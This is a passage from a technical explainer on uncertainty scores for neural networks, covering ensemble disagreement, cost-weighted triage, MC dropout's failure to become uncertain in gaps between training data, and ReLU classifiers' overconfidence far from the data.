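Squaring this and averaging over the members gives the two squared parts and a cross term, 2(f̄ − y) times the average of (fₘ − f̄). That average is zero, because f̄ is the members' mean. What remains is

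average of (fₘ − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + average of (fₘ − f̄)²

In words, the average squared error of the members equals the squared error of the ensemble plus the disagreement.

| Members' predictions | True outcome | Average squared error of members | Squared error of ensemble | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 14 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 and 14 | 20 | 68 | 64 | 4 |
| 12 and 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
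| 12 and 12 | 20 | 64 | 64 | 0 |

Neither term on the right can be negative, so the members' average squared error is at least as large as the disagreement. When disagreement is high, the members' average squared error must therefore be high too, although the ensemble's own prediction may be exactly right. For example, if two members predict 10 and 14 and the true value is 12, their average is correct. When disagreement is low, the error may be small or large, because, as *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) notes, disagreement does not depend on the true outcome.

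Krogh and Vedelsby wrote that low disagreement does not necessarily imply low error, and that strongly biased networks agree even on inputs outside the training set. They used disagreement to choose which new examples to label. With five networks learning a square wave, adding the inputs with the highest disagreement reduced the error significantly more than adding random ones. Choosing examples this way relies on high disagreement being a sign of error, which the identity guarantees. Triage also relies on low disagreement being a sign that a prediction is safe, which the identity does not support.

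Adding members to an ensemble does not remove an error that all members share. If each member's error is a shared part b plus an individual part, independent of the others, with mean zero and variance v, then an ensemble of M members has an expected squared error of b² + v/M and an expected disagreement of v(1 − 1/M). For b = 10, v = 1 and five members, these are 100.2 and 0.8. Adding members cannot bring the expected squared error below 100, and the expected disagreement would be the same if b were 0.

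Ensemble members can share errors even when they are flexible enough to fit any pattern. If a thermometer reads 2 degrees too high throughout the training data, every member learns to predict 2 degrees too high. Held-out data would reveal the straight line's misfit, but not this error if the readings come from the same thermometer. Misleading cues in the inputs, such as the clinicians' measurement marks on skin lesions, can have the same effect.

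The members of a deep ensemble also train on the same data set, so their disagreement doesn't measure how much predictions would change with a different one. To measure this variation, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 data sets from their artificial curve and trained ten networks on each. Predictions varied more across these 200 networks than across a ten-member ensemble trained on a single data set. All the other methods they tested also underestimated the variation, including ensembles whose members train on different resamples of the data.

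*Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) points out that the identity in this form holds only for squared error. This includes the squared error of probability forecasts for yes/no questions. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) cites an extension by Wood and colleagues to a wider family of losses that includes the log score.

No such simple relation holds for classifiers judged by the number of wrong answers, and *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles* (2018) notes that the ensemble can even do worse than its average member. Suppose three members vote on three yes/no cases, and each is right on a different one. Each member has an error rate of two thirds, but the majority is wrong every time. When two members choose different classes, at least one must be wrong, but members that all choose the same class may all be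 wrong.

### When some errors cost more than others

An uncertainty score can also mislead even when the model's probabilities are exactly right. Suppose that missing a disease does 100 units of harm and a false alarm does 1. A system declares one patient healthy at a 1% probability of disease and raises the alarm for another at 60%. The first prediction is less uncertain, but its expected harm is 1 unit, compared with 0.4 for the second.

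| Decision | Chance of error | Cost of error | Expected loss | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare the first patient healthy | 1% | 100 | 1.0 | 0.08 |
| Raise the alarm for the second patient | 40% | 1 | 0.4 | 0.97 |

A reviewer who had time for only one case and chose it by entropy would pick the second patient, although the first has two and a half times the expected loss. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't reflect how serious each error would be.

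Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, tried to make epistemic uncertainty more useful in such cases by splitting it by class. They approximate the mutual information by a sum with one term for each class k:

Cₖ = Var(pₖ) / (2μₖ)

Here μₖ is the average probability of class k over the passes or members, and Var(pₖ) is the variance of that probability. The formula approximates the entropy near the average prediction with a quadratic whose curvature for class k is −1/μₖ. Dividing by μₖ matters for rare classes because a probability that averages close to 0 can vary only a little. With a standard deviation of 0.03, a class that averages 0.06 contributes 0.0075 to the sum, and a class that averages 0.70 contributes 0.0006.

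They tested the idea on 39,970 retinal photographs from three collections, 7,948 of them in the test set. Each photograph had one of four grades of diabetic retinopathy, and the two more severe grades counted as critical because they require treatment. The miss rate is the share of accepted critical images that the system puts in a safe grade. One of their scores is the largest Cₖ among the critical grades. Another, the cross-boundary score, is high when probability shifts between a safe and a critical grade from one pass to the next.

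The table gives the average miss rate across all coverage levels and, in brackets, the miss rate when the system accepts 80% of the images. A dash marks an unreported figure.

| Score | Bayesian network | MC dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.604 (40.1%) | 0.249 (29.4%) | – |
| Mutual information | 0.436 (33.9%) | 0.425 (45.9%) | 0.354 (–) |
| Largest critical Cₖ | 0.285 (30.2%) | 0.419 (39.0%) | 0.390 (31.4%) |
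| Cross-boundary score | 0.416 (33.5%) | 0.197 (31.6%) | 0.223 (23.7%) |

With the Bayesian network, using the largest critical Cₖ cut the average miss rate by about 35% compared with mutual information. The practical gain at 80% coverage was much smaller. The miss rates have different denominators because the number of critical images sent for review depended on the score. Based on the published figures, the system accepted and wrongly called safe about 390 critical images with the largest critical Cₖ, 401 with mutual information and 413 with entropy.

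Without review, the network would have missed 655 of the 1,777 critical images, or 37%. The miss rate among the images accepted using entropy was therefore higher than it would have been with no review. Selecting images by entropy did send about 240 of the missed images to a reviewer, but it also sent about 500 critical images that the network had already graded as critical.

With MC dropout, entropy did better than the largest critical Cₖ. At 80% coverage, entropy had the lowest miss rate of the ten scores compared, and only the cross-boundary score had a lower average miss rate. Entropy was also better at reducing errors of every kind, even with the Bayesian network, where its average error rate was 0.127, compared with 0.143 for the largest critical Cₖ.

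Toure and Stephens attribute the reversal to the quadratic approximation, which by their own check was reliable for only 22% of the most severe images under dropout, compared with 63% for the Bayesian network. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the largest critical Cₖ still did worse than ordinary mutual information in the deep ensemble, where the approximation was reliable for 85% of those images.

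Most of the gain may come from building the clinically important distinction into the score, which does not require the new formula. In a footnote, Toure and Stephens report that they also merged the four grades into two groups, safe and critical, and computed ordinary mutual information for that two-way choice. With the Bayesian network, this score had an average miss rate of 0.284, practically the same as the largest critical Cₖ. They left it out of the main comparison, partly because it was numerically unstable.

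### Computing the expected cost

If the class probabilities are right, a more direct solution is to calculate the expected cost of every possible decision. This is the sum, over the classes, of each class's probability times the cost of making that decision when that class is the true one. The system then chooses the decision with the lowest expected cost and uses that cost as the score. The results below use the same costs as before, 100 for a missed disease and 1 for a false alarm.

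| Probability of disease | Cheaper decision | Expected cost | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | declare healthy | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1% | raise alarm | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 10% | raise alarm | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 50% | raise alarm | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 99% | raise alarm | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Suppose a missed disease costs 100 and a false alarm costs 1. The expected cost of the better decision is then highest at a disease probability of about 1%, where declaring the patient healthy and raising the alarm have almost the same expected cost. Predictions of 1% and 99% have the same entropy, but their expected costs differ by a factor of 99. If a review costs 0.5 and always finds the truth, it is worth doing for probabilities between 0.5% and 50%. No entropy threshold can select that range, because entropy is the same for p and 1 − p.

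Part of the problem therefore comes from the choice of score rather than the model. None of the ten scores in the retinopathy comparison was an expected cost, so the study doesn't show whether splitting epistemic uncertainty by class improves on this simpler calculation.

Calculating expected cost requires accurate probabilities for rare outcomes. Suppose a missed case of disease has a cost of 100, and a network gives a 0.1% probability of disease to a group of patients of whom 1% are ill. The network would classify them as healthy at a computed expected cost of 0.1 each, when the true figure is 1.0, and they would go to the back of the review queue. Averaging over an ensemble would not correct the probability if all the members underestimated it.

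## Does MC dropout become more uncertain in gaps between the training data?

A gap is a sparse region with training data on both sides. For example, the training data for a model of repair costs might include many claims for small cars and many for vans, but almost none for the sizes in between. Several plausible curves cross such a gap, so epistemic uncertainty should be higher there than at its edges. A Gaussian process shows this increase. With the kernel and noise variance from the earlier example and one observation each at −3 and 3, its variance is about 0.01 at the observations and almost 1 halfway between them. MC dropout often fails to show this increase, and in the simplest networks it cannot, however they are trained.

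### Why one hidden layer is not enough

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved this for networks with a single layer of ReLU units between input and output, when dropout acts on those hidden units but not on the inputs. Hidden unit i computes max(0, aᵢ(x)), where aᵢ(x) is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. On each pass, dropout multiplies the unit by zᵢ, which is 0 with probability p, the dropout rate, and 1 otherwise. The output is

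f(x) = b + Σ zᵢ wᵢ max(0, aᵢ(x))

Only the zᵢ are random. Each has variance p(1 − p), and they are independent of each other, so the variances of the terms simply add up:

Var f(x) = p(1 − p) Σ wᵢ² max(0, aᵢ(x))²

Along any straight line through the input space, each squared term is either constant, or it is zero on one side of a point and a rising parabola on the other. Both shapes are convex, meaning that a straight line joining two points of the graph never runs below the graph. The variance is a sum of these terms with non-negative multipliers, so it is convex too. Between any two inputs, it therefore cannot exceed the larger of its values at those inputs. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both edges of a gap, it is at most 0.1 throughout the gap. This holds however the weights were chosen, so a better optimizer or a different penalty on large weights would not remove this limit.

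One example is a network with two hidden units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), output weights of 1, no constant term and a dropout rate of 0.5. Dropout turns it into one of four networks, each with probability 1/4.

| Units kept | Output at x = −1 | Output at x = 0 | Output at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| only max(0, x) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| only max(0, −x) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
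| **Variance** | **0.25** | **0** | **0.25** |

The variance is 0.25x². If the training data were at −1 and 1, a triage rule based on this score would accept a case at 0, in the middle of the gap, before any case at −1 or 1.

Outside the range of the training data, the same variance grows without limit, reaching 2.25 at x = 3. The score can therefore do well in a test of extrapolation and still fail in a gap between training data. Gal and Ghahramani's carbon dioxide experiment tested extrapolation, although the proof doesn't cover their networks, which had four or five hidden layers.

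Applying dropout to the inputs as well changes the result only slightly. The variance may no longer be convex, but Foong and colleagues proved that the variance at the origin is no higher than the highest variance among any set of points surrounding it. Engineers often shift their data so that each input averages zero, which puts the origin at the center of the data.

The variance formula also applies to a deeper network if dropout acts only on its last hidden layer. The outputs of that layer, hᵢ(x), then replace the ramps, and the variance is p(1 − p) Σ wᵢ² hᵢ(x)². This is a weighted measure of how large the hidden outputs are, so it can peak in a gap only if they happen to be large there.

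### The fault lies in the approximation

A convex variance is not always wrong, since even exact Bayesian inference gives one in linear regression. Foong and colleagues therefore checked what exact inference would give for a network with one hidden layer of 50 units, using data in two clusters centred at (−1, −1) and (1, 1). As references, they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that draws samples from the posterior, and the Gaussian process that such a network approaches as the number of hidden units grows. The two references agreed almost perfectly, and both were much more uncertain between the clusters than at them. MC dropout was as confident between the clusters as at the data.

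Dropout lacks coordination between the weights. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, explain this problem for mean-field variational inference, which gives every weight its own independent normal distribution. Curves can agree at the data and spread out in the gap only if a change in one weight comes with compensating changes in others. If the weights vary independently, changes that spread the curves in the gap also worsen their fit at the data. Dropout has the same problem because it switches units on and off independently.

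For mean-field inference in a one-layer ReLU network, the later paper by Foong and colleagues proves a weaker limit. Let r be a point between p and q. On certain lines, such as those through the origin when r is closer to the origin than p and q are,

Var f(r) ≤ Var f(p) + Var f(q)

With a standard deviation of 0.1 at both ends, this allows at most about 0.14 in between.

The workshop paper also shows that an ordinary test can miss the problem. To create gap splits, standard regression data sets were each sorted by one input at a time, and the middle third was held out for testing. Mean-field inference was among the best methods on the usual random splits, but on the gap splits it failed catastrophically for two of the data sets, doing about as badly as a network with no uncertainty over its weights. The linearized Laplace approximation, an older method that allows correlations between weights,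 did well on the random splits and had no such failures on the gap splits.

Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, argues that the mean-field limit matters little for large networks. The limit applies only to regression and only on some lines in the input space. For a box-shaped region, the bound on the variance inside is the sum of the variances at all the corners. A box with ten inputs has 1,024 corners, so the variance inside could be as much as 1,024 times the average at the corners.

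That objection does not apply to the dropout result, which holds along every straight line and for any number of inputs. However, Foong and colleagues acknowledge that when a data set has many inputs, the region enclosed by the training examples may have a very small volume, so a new case may seldom lie between old ones in the sense used in the proof. The result matters most for problems with few inputs, such as measurements across a map or over time.

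### Two layers could do it, but training does not get there

A second hidden layer removes the restriction in principle. Foong and colleagues proved that a large enough dropout network with two hidden layers can approximate any continuous mean and variance functions at once, as closely as desired, over a bounded region.

The two-unit example gives an idea of how the construction works. A unit in the second layer can combine the two ramps into a hump:

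h(x) = max(0, 1 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x))

This is 1 at x = 0 and falls to 0 at x = −1 and x = 1. Suppose the second layer has two copies of this unit, with output weights of 1 and −1. If dropout keeps both or neither, they add nothing to the output. If it keeps only one, the output moves up or down by h(x). At a dropout rate of 0.5, this adds 0.5h(x)² to the variance, which is 0.5 in the middle of the gap and 0 at the data. The average prediction stays the same. The first layer needs many copies of its ramps, so that dropping some of them hardly changes the hump.

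This works only if dropout is not applied to the inputs. In a network with a single input, dropping that input makes the prediction the same everywhere, however many layers follow. Foong and colleagues showed that such a network cannot have low standard deviations at two points where its average predictions are very different. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the two averages can differ by at most four times the larger standard deviation.

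The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. To test this, Foong and colleagues trained networks of increasing depth on the two-cluster data and compared them with the matching Gaussian process at 300 points along the line through both clusters. The standard deviation from dropout was often about a tenth of the Gaussian process's between the clusters, and somewhat too large at the clusters. Adding layers did not help. A prior with less variance made dropout less overconfident in the gap, but also more underconfident at the data.

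They then fitted a two-layer network directly to the mean and variance of the Gaussian process, so that its uncertainty correctly peaked in the gap, and gradually switched to the usual dropout objective. By the end of training, the peak had disappeared. Poor optimization alone cannot explain this, because training moved the network away from a good solution.

The training objective may explain this. By Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, the average squared error over dropout passes at a training point includes the variance between passes. Training therefore reduces the variance at the data, but no term in the objective rewards variance in the gap. The penalty on large weights even discourages a hump like the one above, because the extra units that produce it need non-zero weights and do not improve the fit.

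### A newer test with the same outcome

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2026), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested dropout networks with two hidden layers, whose uncertainty could in principle peak in the gap. Their one-dimensional curve combined a sine wave with a random quadratic. They drew inputs between −1.3 and 1.3 but left out those from −0.5 to 0.5, and trained on 15, 50 or 150 points. They compared the dropout networks with a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network whose weights they sampled with a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

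Both reference methods gave wider intervals in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but the dropout intervals had nearly the same width everywhere, whether the network was trained on 15 points or 150. When Djupskås and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0.05 to 0.2, the dropout intervals widened by about the same amount in the gap as where there were data.

In two dimensions, they cut a circular hole out of the training data and put ripples inside it that neither model could have predicted from the remaining data. They gave the Gaussian process 500 training points and the dropout network 10,000, so that both fitted the training region about equally well. The Gaussian process's variance was higher in the hole, but dropout variance was constant across the whole area, although the network's errors in the hole were large. A review queue ordered by dropout variance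 would do little better than chance at finding the cases in the hole.

Combining the predictions of several dropout networks trained from different random seeds widened the intervals in the gap, because the networks' predictions differed more where data were scarce. The intervals then looked more like those of the reference methods, and training the networks without dropout brought their shape closer still. Most of the useful signal thus came from differences between training runs. This makes the method a kind of ensemble, which takes several times as much computation to train. Ensemble members can also agree on inputs they have not learned, as a later section explains.

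These experiments used small networks, with 32 units per hidden layer in one dimension and 124 in two, and the dropout rate was always 0.15. The dropout network also used ReLU activations while the Bayesian network used tanh, which could explain part of the difference between them. Djupskås and colleagues want more experiments before anyone rejects the method entirely. Earlier tests by Foong and colleagues avoided the mismatch in activations by using ReLU in both the dropout networks and the references. With a dropout rate of 0.05, they also found no peak in uncertainty in the gap. Neither group tested networks as large as those that hospitals or car makers use.

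### When the score chooses which examples to label

Active learning uses a model's uncertainty to choose which examples people label next, much as triage uses it to choose which cases they review. Foong and colleagues tried active learning on Naval, a ship propulsion data set with 11,934 records and 14 inputs. The inputs vary mostly along one direction, so many records lie roughly between others.

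Each run began with five randomly chosen records. The researchers then trained the model, found the record with the highest predictive variance and added it to the training set, repeating these steps 50 times. The table compares the final test errors with those after adding 50 random records instead, averaged over 20 seeds. A model that always predicted the average would have an error of about 1. The Gaussian process has no layers, so its columns refer to the network it corresponds to.

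| Method | Choice of records | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | highest variance | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian process | random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| MC dropout | highest variance | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| MC dropout | random | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Mean-field inference | highest variance | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
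| Mean-field inference | random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Choosing by variance cut the Gaussian process's error by at least two thirds. With one-layer dropout networks, it tripled the error compared with ignoring the score. It lowered the error from 0.43 to 0.38 with three layers. With two or four layers, the difference between the two ways of choosing was within the statistical noise.

Gaps explain only some of this. With one layer, mean-field inference picked too many records on the outside of the data and none from the clusters nearest the centre, as the theory would suggest. Dropout did sometimes pick records near the centre. Its main problem was that its variance stayed high in clusters it had already picked many records from, so it kept picking from them.

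### More data, same spread

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already explained why dropout's uncertainty might not change with new data. Training minimizes the average loss over the data set plus a penalty on the weights. If every example appears 100 times instead of once, the average is unchanged, so the same weights are optimal. The same weights and dropout rate then produce the same spread between passes.

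If the copies were separate measurements that happened to agree, a Bayesian would become much more certain. For an unknown mean with prior variance 1 and noise variance 1, the posterior variance after n observations is 1/(n + 1), which is 0.5 after one observation and about 0.01 after 100.

Osband and colleagues also worked out what dropout does when a linear network has only to estimate a mean. The network adds up the outputs of d units, each of which dropout keeps with probability k. After training, the ratio of the standard deviation to the average prediction is

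√((1 − k) / (dk))

For ten units and k = 0.5, this is about 0.32. The standard deviation is then 3.2 for an estimate of 10 and 32 for an estimate of 100, whether the estimates come from five observations or five million. In this example the score depends on the size of the prediction, not on the amount of data. They saw similar behaviour in a regression network with two hidden layers of 20 units, whose dropout spread did not shrink as they added data.

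They call the duplication argument "somewhat contrived", and it assumes that the penalty on the weights stays fixed. In Gal and Ghahramani's derivation, the penalty for a given prior should weaken as the data set grows, so duplicating the data could change the weights. Foong and colleagues set the penalty this way in their experiments and still found the failures described above. Another possible fix is to learn the dropout rate from the data, as a variant called concrete dropout does. Osband and colleagues accept that this improves the approximation but note that it doesn't guarantee how close the result is to exact inference.

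The argument also applies only to copying the whole data set. Copying just one cluster would give it more weight in the average loss, and the spread there might well shrink. The argument therefore does not prove that dropout fails to distinguish dense regions from sparse ones. The repeated choices on Naval are more direct evidence of that failure.

### Is dropout Bayesian inference at all?

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that, contrary to Gal and Ghahramani's Bayesian interpretation, dropout approximates the posterior so poorly that the method is essentially not Bayesian.

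They point out that dropout can produce only a finite set of models, because each weight either keeps its trained value or is set to zero. In a test with a ten-weight model, dropout could produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 curves. The true curve was not among them, although the model could represent it, so dropout gave it a probability of zero. Dropout also always produces a distribution with several peaks, even when the true posterior has only one. The positions of these peaks result from setting weights to zero and do not reflect what the data leave uncertain.

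The zero probability matters less for triage than it may seem to, because an ensemble of five networks also assigns zero probability to every function except its five members, and their disagreement may still be useful. Farquhar argues more generally that strict Bayesian principles class all approximations as "not rational" and so give no basis for choosing between them. He would judge an approximation by how well it serves a particular decision.

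Le Folgoc and colleagues' other interpretation, which is more relevant to that standard, treats dropout as a changed model in which every weight has an on/off switch. Training finds a single best value for each weight but leaves the switch probability where the user set it. The switches are the only source of randomness between passes, so data can affect the spread only through the trained weights. The usual training objective does not favor weights that produce a larger spread where examples are missing.

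## What happens to a classifier's scores far from its training data?

In a dropout network with one hidden layer, the variance of the output can grow without limit as inputs move away from the training data. A classifier also passes its raw outputs, called logits, through the softmax function. Far from the data, softmax tends to push the probability of one class towards 1, so a classifier can be most confident about the inputs that least resemble its training examples.

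With two classes, softmax depends only on the difference z between the two logits, and the first class has probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This probability flattens out near 0 and 1 as z moves away from zero, which is called saturation. Suppose a network has a single input x, its training inputs lie between −1 and 1, and z = 2x. At x = 1, on the edge of the data, its confidence is 0.88. At x = 5, its confidence is 0.99995, and the entropy has fallen from 0.53 bits to less than 0.001. A triage rule based on entropy would therefore accept the prediction at x = 5 before the one at x = 1.

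### Why ReLU classifiers become certain

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens in nearly every direction for nearly every classifier built from ReLU units. As long as the same units stay active, meaning that their outputs are above zero, the whole network is an affine function,

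f(x) = Vx + a

where V is a matrix with one row per class and a is a list of constants. Convolutions, residual connections and pooling do not change this. A network has finitely many units, so it divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, each with its own V and a.

Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it away from the origin in a straight line. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, so the line cannot leave a region and return to it. Because there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

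In that last region, the logit of class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ is row k of V. Each logit is now a straight line in α. If class m has the steepest one, its probability is

1 / (1 + Σ exp(α(vₖ − vₘ)·x + aₖ − aₘ))

where the sum runs over the other classes. The factor multiplying α is negative in every term, so the sum shrinks to zero as α grows, and the probability of class m approaches 1.

The theorem requires that no region's V has two identical rows, because the logits of two such classes would grow at the same rate and neither class's confidence could approach 1. Two logits can also have equal slopes for particular inputs, so the result holds for almost every x. Hein and colleagues consider the condition on V very weak and can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating it.

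Temperature scaling only moves the overconfidence farther from the training data. Dividing the logits by 4 in the example lowers the confidence at x = 5 from 0.99995 to 0.92, but the confidence reaches 0.99995 again at x = 20. Raising the acceptance threshold doesn't help either, because the confidence exceeds any threshold below 1 if the input is far enough away.

Softmax is not the only cause, because a radial basis function network with a softmax output behaves differently. Each of its logits is a weighted sum of terms exp(−γd²), where d is the distance to a training point and γ is a constant. Far from all the training points, every logit is close to zero, so each of K classes gets a probability of about 1/K. The network resembles a Gaussian process in this respect.

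To measure how far from the training data a network becomes highly confident, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until the network was 99.9% confident in some class. They also tested networks trained to have low confidence on noise images and on the highest-confidence variations of those images that they could find.

| Training images | Median factor, ordinary training | Median factor, noise training |
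|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.5 | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| House numbers | 28.1 | 49.8 |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 8.1 | 45.3 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 9.9 | 9.9 |

The extra training moved the point of near-certainty further out on three of the four collections, but could not remove it.

### Disagreement can vanish with distance

An ensemble or a dropout network produces several sets of logits for each input. These may differ more and more as the input moves away from the training data, but scores computed from the probabilities may not reflect the growing differences. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) tried to explain why such scores had done poorly in tests on hospital records (described in a later section).

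Their theorem concerns any number of ReLU classifiers with a softmax output, which may be ensemble members or dropout passes. One coordinate of the input grows without limit while the others stay fixed. For each classifier, the input then ends up in one unbounded region. If the matrix V of that region has no zero entries, for every one of the classifiers, four scores converge to fixed values:

- the largest averaged class probability
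- the variance of the class probabilities across members, averaged over the classes
- the predictive entropy
- the mutual information

The condition on V means that, in the final region, every input affects every logit. Ulmer and Cinà need it because they work with each score's gradient, which measures its sensitivity to small changes in the input. A simpler explanation for the convergence is that each member's logits eventually follow straight lines, so its probabilities approach a limit, and so do the scores computed from them.

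The limit may be low or high. For two ensemble members with logit differences x and 3x, it is low because both favour the same class. For two with x and −x, it is high because they favour opposite classes.

| Logit differences | x | Probabilities of class 1 | Variance of logit differences | Variance of probabilities | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and 3x | 1 | 0.73 and 0.95 | 1 | 0.012 | 0.07 |
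| x and 3x | 10 | 0.99995 and almost exactly 1 | 100 | almost 0 | 0.00002 |
| x and −x | 1 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 1 | 0.053 | 0.16 |
| x and −x | 10 | 0.99995 and 0.00005 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.999 |

At any given x, the disagreement between members before softmax is the same in both pairs, and it grows with distance. After softmax, the disagreement falls toward zero with distance in the first pair but rises toward its maximum in the second.

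Far enough from the data, each member usually puts all its probability on one class, so the ensemble's prediction is just a vote count. With two classes and five members, a unanimous vote has an entropy of 0 bits, a 4–1 split 0.72 bits and a 3–2 split 0.97 bits. Once every member has reached its limit, moving the input ten times further away doesn't change the entropy. Triage therefore depends on whether the members happen to choose different classes, which the theorem doesn't determine.

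Ulmer and Cinà illustrated the result with two interlocking crescents of points in two dimensions. Single networks, MC dropout and ordinary ensembles all gave constant uncertainty over large, open-ended areas. An ensemble whose training encourages its members to differ did so over less of the space. Uncertainty still varied along the boundaries between classes, where a small step changes the probabilities. A boundary parallel to an axis would break the theorem's condition, because moving along it does not affect the prediction. In one of their plots, about 6% of the points had a V with a zero entry, all in one region.

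### A partial repair in the last layer

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that a small change keeps a two-class network from becoming completely certain. Their method keeps the trained network but replaces the weights of its last layer with a Gaussian distribution around their trained values. For each input, the logit difference then has a mean m and a standard deviation s, and the usual approximation to the averaged probability gives

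confidence ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−|m| / √(1 + πs²/8)))

Far from the data, m and s both grow in proportion to the distance. The fraction in the exponent therefore levels off, and so does the confidence.

Suppose the slope in the earlier example, z = 2x, now has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so that m = 2x and s = x for positive x. The confidence is 0.84 at x = 1 and 0.95 at x = 5, and it levels off near 0.96. This is better than 0.99995, but confidence still rises with distance, so the score ranks the cases in the wrong order and triage would accept the furthest predictions first.

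Very far from the training data, almost every slope drawn from the Gaussian gives near-certainty for one class or the other, so the averaged probability approaches the share of slopes that are positive. For this Gaussian the exact share is 97.7%, slightly above the approximation. The method is in effect a vote with infinitely many members, and the limit is lower only if a larger share of the slopes are negative. Raising the standard deviation to 4 lowers the limit to 0.69, but it also lowers the confidence at x = 1 from 0.84 to 0.68.

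Kristiadi and colleagues mostly obtained the Gaussian from a Laplace approximation, which derives the spread from the curvature of the training loss around the trained weights. This method works on an already trained network and, in the two-class approximation above, never changes the predicted class. The spread also depends on a prior variance, which they chose to balance high confidence on held-out familiar images against low confidence on random noise.

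One two-class test used the two kinds of photograph that were hardest to tell apart in a ten-class collection. On noise images multiplied by 100, average confidence fell from 98.9% to 50.6%, close to the two-class minimum of 50%. On ordinary test images, it fell from 96.3% to 76.4%. The AUROC for distinguishing the noise from the test images rose from 0.11 to 0.995.

The theorem covers only two classes, and the experiments with more classes were less consistent. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer method worked very well for photographs and house numbers. It failed for handwritten digits, where the average confidence on the noise was still 99.9%. The AUROC was 0.096, which means the classifier was usually more confident on noise than on real digits. A Laplace approximation over all the layers lowered the average confidence to 55.6% and raised the AUROC to 0.973, but it took about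 22 seconds to process the test digits, compared with 0.9 seconds for the last-layer method.

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, instead add an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. Its logit is a positively weighted sum of the squares of the network's last-layer features. The ordinary logits grow only in proportion to the features, so the extra logit eventually exceeds them. If an ordinary logit is 2x and the extra one is 0.1x², the extra one is larger once x exceeds 20. The proof applies only far from the training data. The method relies on training with a separate collection of unfamiliar images to recognize unfamiliar inputs closer to the training data.

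### Networks that the theorems do not cover

For confidence to approach 1, the gap between the largest logit and the others must grow without limit. Layer normalization prevents this growth by rescaling a layer's outputs to a standard size for each input, which keeps everything computed from them bounded. Rashid and colleagues note that networks with layer normalization therefore do not have the problem in the form Hein and colleagues described. Batch normalization does not prevent the growth, because it keeps the logits bounded on the training set but not on new inputs. Layer normalization or a close variant is standard in transformers, the design behind most language models, while many image networks use batch normalization.

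Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied the same effect for numerical predictions. They analysed infinitely wide networks trained to convergence and averaged the output over random starting weights. A single layer normalization anywhere in the network keeps this average bounded for every input. Without it, some training sets make the outputs grow indefinitely. In their tests on simple curves, ordinary ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the data indefinitely, while networks with layer normalization soon levelled off.

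Bounded logits can still be large, so layer normalization keeps confidence from converging to 1 far from the data but doesn't ensure low confidence there. A gap of 10 between two logits already gives a confidence of 0.99995.

The proofs also assume ReLU or similar piecewise-linear units. Many newer networks use a smooth variant, GELU, and Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results extend to it. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) measured a GELU network whose predictions diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit, like a ReLU unit, grows on one side and flattens out on the other.

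### Do real inputs get that far from the data?

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, object that magnifying an input is a poor model of unfamiliar data. Magnification is the obvious way to create an outlier in a two-dimensional plot, but pixel values have a maximum, so an image multiplied by 2,000 is no longer a valid image. A digit classifier is more likely to be given a picture of a shoe than a digit with pixels brighter than that maximum.

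They argue that deep networks often do the opposite with such pictures. The last-layer features respond to whatever distinguishes the training classes, such as the strokes of a digit. A shoe has few such traits, so its features tend to be weaker or occur in unusual combinations. Weaker features shrink all the logits, as temperature scaling does. If the features are half as strong, a logit gap of 4 becomes 2, and the confidence drops from 0.98 to 0.88.

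Pearce and colleagues trained networks on five image collections and tested each network on the other four. The entropy of a single network separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an average AUROC of 0.884, far better than chance. The AUROC rose to 0.926 when they instead scored each image by its estimated density, meaning how common its combination of last-layer features was in the training data.

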